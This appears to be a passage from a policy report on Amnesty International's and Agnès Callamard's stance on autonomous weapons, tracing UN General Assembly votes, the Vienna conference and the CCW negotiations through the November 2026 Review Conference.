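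Amnesty proposed a two-tier treaty like the one Stop Killer Robots wanted, including a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Of the treaty's provisions, the ban on weapons that target people would affect policing most. Amnesty worded it to cover any system that is triggered by the presence of people or uses human characteristics as target profiles. Police weapons are almost always for use against people, so the ban would keep autonomous ones out of police hands. Callamard had not asked for this ban in her own statement, though it is consistent with what she said. The draft before the CCW in September 2026 did not include it. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the ban added, along with a reference to human rights law, but was willing to leave both to later negotiations.

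### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty say that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Callamard's own claims seem to support their argument. If a machine cannot distinguish a civilian from a fighter, sending it to attack people among civilians is already illegal, and a treaty would only repeat that ban.

The Harvard clinic replied that states do not agree on what existing law requires. It quoted the Red Cross, which feared that some states would develop and use weapons that others considered unlawful. A specific rule would settle many of these disputes in advance, and could prohibit development and production as well as use. The clinic also argued that those who wrote the Geneva Conventions would have assumed that only humans could apply force, and so had no reason to say that a human must decide.

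An older rule, the Martens Clause, might fill the gap. Under the clause, people in cases no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clinic thought autonomous weapons violated both, and cited surveys and open letters as evidence of public opposition. A government that wants these weapons seems unlikely to give them up because of such a general phrase, which is a reason to write a more precise rule.

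Precedents give the clinic's reply some support. In the 1990s states disagreed about whether existing law allowed blinding lasers, and banned them anyway. Some states said that existing law was adequate for cluster munitions, but others adopted a treaty against them in 2008. The clinic reported in 2021 that 110 states had joined the treaty, and that the United States, which had not, had carried out only one cluster munition strike since its adoption. The treaty may not have been the only reason for that restraint. But Amnesty International (2026) reported that several states had withdrawn, or announced they would withdraw, from treaties including those on cluster munitions and landmines.

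States could also clarify the law without a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers who value political declarations and guidance on existing law because these can influence behaviour and prepare the ground for binding rules. Others fear that a modest result now would make a stronger one harder to get later. Guidance could help an army that wants to obey the law but is unsure how, though it would do little about one that has decided the law permits what it is doing.

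### Can "meaningful human control" be law?

Callamard wanted the law to preserve meaningful human control, but she did not define that term. Critics can fairly ask how an officer or a court would know whether an attack met the standard. States have also not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. An interviewee in Le Monde (2026) said the lack of an agreed legal definition made it difficult to call the AI systems now used on battlefields autonomous.

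Human Rights Watch answered by dividing the standard into parts that a treaty could regulate separately. The 2024 Stop Killer Robots submission already included some of these, such as the operator's understanding of the system and limits on time and place. Human Rights Watch also wanted to limit types of target and to require technology that is predictable and reliable and lets the operator intervene. The 2026 Geneva draft contained some of this, including provisions to make systems predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

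This shows negotiators what to regulate but not how strictly. It does not specify whether a loitering munition may search for twenty minutes or six hours, or how well an operator must understand a neural network that its own designers cannot fully explain. An operator's presence also does not guarantee control. Stop Killer Robots has warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, which may lead an operator to approve every target on the screen.

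Still, vagueness is a weak reason to reject the standard. The rule of proportionality depends on the word "excessive", which no treaty has quantified, yet armies train their officers to apply the rule. Human Rights Watch saw an advantage in a broad general duty because it would close loopholes that negotiators had not foreseen. The main danger is that states would sign the treaty and then interpret it loosely, so much would depend on how precise its specific limits were.

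### Outside Geneva

Callamard's last point in 2023 was to welcome the decision to negotiate in "alternative forums", which Coyle had recommended after the failure in 2021. Human Rights Watch later said such a forum should include decisions by vote, clear deadlines and a place for civil society. Voting would remove the veto that Russia and the United States had been able to use, but it would not make either country join the treaty.

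The campaigners kept working through the CCW. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch urged CCW members to adopt the draft text and agree to start negotiations, and the Red Cross called the coming Review Conference a key opportunity. In November the conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate (ICRC, 2026), which makes Callamard's doubts about the CCW look sound.

### What else Callamard has said

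Callamard seems to have said little else about autonomous weapons since 2021, apart from the 2024 chapter with Horn. She has spoken more often about other uses of AI. In her preface to Amnesty International's 2023/24 annual report, she warned about unregulated generative AI, facial recognition and spyware but did not mention autonomous weapons, although Amnesty sent the UN its submission on them the same month the report came out.

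Callamard (2026) returned to the subject in April 2026, in one sentence of *Secretary General Agnès Callamard's reflections on the state of human rights*. Among the previous year's encouraging events, she listed that 156 states had "voted for negotiations on an international instrument on autonomous weapons systems" in a General Assembly committee. That overstates the resolution, which Stop Killer Robots quoted as calling on the CCW's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

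She signed the preface as Secretary General, and Amnesty used the same title for her in its press release of 21 April 2026. Other people at Amnesty have continued to speak for it on these weapons. Before the November conference, an Amnesty programme director said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026).

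Amnesty has also backed a broader demand. In June 2026 it published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, in which a group of organisations and individuals called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The demand would cover software that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer. The treaty Callamard endorsed in 2023 would probably not cover that software, because a human still selects the target.

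## The General Assembly, Vienna and the Geneva talks, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, supporters of a treaty worked in both New York and Geneva. The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, so neither Russia nor the United States can block a resolution, but its disarmament resolutions are only recommendations. The CCW in Geneva could adopt a binding protocol, but only by consensus. A large majority in New York could put pressure on the objectors in Geneva but not overrule them.

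### Votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly votes on each of these resolutions twice, once in its First Committee in the autumn and again in plenary (the full Assembly), usually in December. All 193 members sit on the committee too, but attendance varies between the two votes, so the totals for one resolution can differ noticeably.

| Year | Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) | Against in the plenary |
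|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | – | – |

Austria led the first resolution, 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). In it, member states affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons. They also asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), but did not ask anyone to negotiate. In committee, Niger and the four states that later opposed the resolution in the plenary voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. The UN General Assembly's voting record lists 26 members that did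 not vote in the plenary, so the lower total there, seven weeks after the committee vote, does not show that support had collapsed.

One delegation, apparently Russia's, told the committee that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. It also complained of the draft's "undue focus" on human rights and ethics, according to the verbatim record (United Nations, 2023).

The second resolution, 79/62, set up talks in New York open to every UN member. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that the Assembly also reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. India, which had opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine among the other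 abstainers. All five border Russia, and they may have been reluctant to support limits on weapons they might need against it.

The 2025 resolution, which Callamard later praised, asked the CCW's members to prepare for negotiations but did not ask them to begin. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States among the six countries that voted against it. The United States had voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons two years earlier, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). The 156 votes in favour that Callamard cited were from the First Committee, and the total rose to 164 in the plenary.

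Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a comparison of press coverage, suggests that the fourth resolution passed in October 2026. Given the date, this was probably the committee vote. Several news outlets described the text as calling for negotiations, which would make it the strongest of the four.

Support in the General Assembly barely changed over four years, even as the requests in its resolutions went from a report to talks and then to negotiations. That steadiness is better evidence of real backing than any single vote total. But a government gives up very little by voting for a non-binding text. Japan voted for the 2023 resolution, and by November 2026 European diplomats were naming it among the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva.

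### Vienna and New York

Austria also held a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, called "Humanity at the Crossroads". More than 1,000 people attended, including representatives of 144 states and international organisations, researchers and campaigners. Delegates did not negotiate a text, but Austria, as chair, published a summary that described broad agreement on the need for human control and called for urgent work on an international legal instrument. The summary has no legal force and doesn't show that every government present agreed with it. Its value was political, because a conference outside the CCW had attracted more states than the CCW has members.

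Amnesty's submission on policing, sent five days before the conference opened, contributed to the report that Guterres published that summer. In the report he repeated a target he had set in 2023, when he and the president of the Red Cross made a joint appeal for new law. Stop Killer Robots quoted him as asking states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". He wanted to prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate the others, a version of the two-tier approach. No state had to meet his deadline, but it fell in the same year as the CCW's next Review Conference, and campaigners planned around both.

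The New York consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) had welcomed them as the first talks open to all states, since about a third of the UN's members do not belong to the CCW. Officials from 96 countries, about half the membership, took part. Patrick Wilcken, an Amnesty researcher on military and policing issues, told Reuters that the technology was moving so fast that states needed to agree on a binding treaty, but the meeting had no power to start negotiating one.

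### The experts' report of September 2026

Meanwhile, the Group of Governmental Experts was working under a CCW mandate, agreed in November 2023, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this "a carefully crafted formula". It let supporters draft what they hoped would become a treaty, while opponents could say they had not agreed to one. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the group had no authority to negotiate or adopt a protocol.

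By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 made up slightly more than half of the convention's 128 members.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, as its Dutch chair later told the conference's preparatory committee. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But states did not necessarily agree on what the text meant. On the last day Turkey said it would join the consensus on a "clear understanding" about the set of elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

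Campaigners differed over how much damage the compromises had done. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law, called the report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and blamed both countries. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), agreed that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but thought it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". If that was right, by September states needed only to decide to start negotiating.

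### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. The week before, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had urged states to use it to start negotiations. Common Dreams quoted Amnesty's programme director as saying that "meaningful constraints need to be put in place now". The Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and the Pope and Guterres backed it.

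Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, proposed a two-year mandate for a legally binding protocol. The United States instead proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, according to Semblen's account of Reuters' reporting.

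European governments were divided. Citing Politico, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States resisted binding rules. Russia did most of the blocking, but it was not alone in opposing such rules.

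Russia first objected on procedural grounds, refusing to let observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, speak. This prevented the conference from adopting its agenda, and delegates met informally all week to get around the problem. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that this deprived the conference of its mandate to review the convention, according to Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

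Løvold tracked the wording of the mandate as it weakened. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another disputed sentence, the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

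On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting. Hardly anyone seemed to know what it meant, since the CCW is itself a framework. During the night the wording went back to a plain protocol. It then changed to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" and no such presumption.

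At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Supporters had already given up any promise that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three both terms were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and announced the deal an hour later.

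Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account of the last two hours only Russia objects. The United States had less reason to object by then, because it mainly opposed binding rules and the commitment to those was already gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the majority gave way because it was afraid of leaving with nothing.

The work is to run through 2027 and 2028, and a group of government experts must report back in 2028. Even if the experts write a complete treaty by then, Russia or the United States could veto its adoption as a protocol.

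### Delay or progress?

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC was milder, expressing regret that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and renewed its call for a binding treaty. Verity Coyle, who had spoken for Amnesty when the 2021 conference failed, now spoke for Human Rights Watch and called the mandate "disappointing". Neither ABC News nor NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) mentioned Amnesty or Callamard in reporting the outcome.

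The officials closest to the process were more pleased. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, described "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Both had reasons to present the week as a success. A diplomat who attended was more modest, saying in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

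The wording of successive mandates gives the optimists some support. After the 2021 conference the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as Stop Killer Robots complained at the time. In 2023 they were asked for a set of elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for an instrument. States have therefore agreed for the first time to produce a document, rather than ideas for one. But the new mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 one, "elaborate", and the instrument could turn out to be a non-binding declaration. This change took five years, which is a long time given how quickly the weapons are developing.

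### Inside or outside the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. Callamard had welcomed a move to other forums in 2023. Campaigners find the idea attractive because of the history of landmines and cluster munitions.

In May 1996 CCW members agreed to new restrictions on landmines that fell well short of a ban. That October Canada invited willing governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 states did so that December. Cluster munitions are an even closer parallel to autonomous weapons. A CCW Review Conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway opened its own talks three months later, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

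Geo News counted around 100 countries that backed binding rules at the November conference, which is roughly enough for a similar attempt. They might not all join a process their allies opposed, and some may have supported a treaty in Geneva partly because they expected it to include the major powers.

The case for staying in the Geneva talks is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either of the earlier treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out much of the world's military research. Armies found landmines useful, but few generals thought the next war would depend on them. By contrast, the United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, which suggests that it expects to rely heavily on autonomous weapons.

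Campaigners answer that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it by making a weapon disreputable and shrinking the market for it. The United States almost stopped using cluster munitions in the years after 2008, which is some evidence for this. The war in Ukraine is evidence against it. Russia has used cluster munitions and landmines there, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty. Four of those five had abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The earlier treaties seem to have worked best on governments that did not expect to fight a large war soon.

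Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update could allow a drone that once needed a pilot to choose its own targets. Outsiders who saw only the wreckage would struggle to prove whether a pilot had been in control. A CCW protocol would face the same problem, so it is a reason to expect less from any treaty, not to prefer Geneva.

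Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or build, even for criminal groups. If so, a treaty among 100 states could help by requiring them to control their own manufacturers and exports, but it would not protect their soldiers or citizens from weapons made elsewhere.

The General Assembly offers a route between the two. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade, for which Amnesty had long campaigned, at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. All UN members can take part in such a process and none has a veto. Russia abstained and has not joined the treaty, so the Assembly could not solve the problem of the missing powers either, although China eventually joined in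 2020.

Staying in the CCW keeps the major powers in the talks, but it does not bring them into a treaty. After thirteen years, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Supporters of staying can reply that a weak rule that Russia and the United States accepted might save more lives than a strict one they ignored. That is possible, but neither country has yet said which binding rule it would accept.

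Rauf expects supporters to watch the next two years before deciding whether to leave the CCW. He thinks a process like Norway's depends on whether the CCW produces anything meaningful in 2027 and 2028 and, if it does not, whether the majority is willing to leave. The compromise may have made leaving harder for now, because any government reluctant to break with Washington can say that the Geneva talks are continuing.
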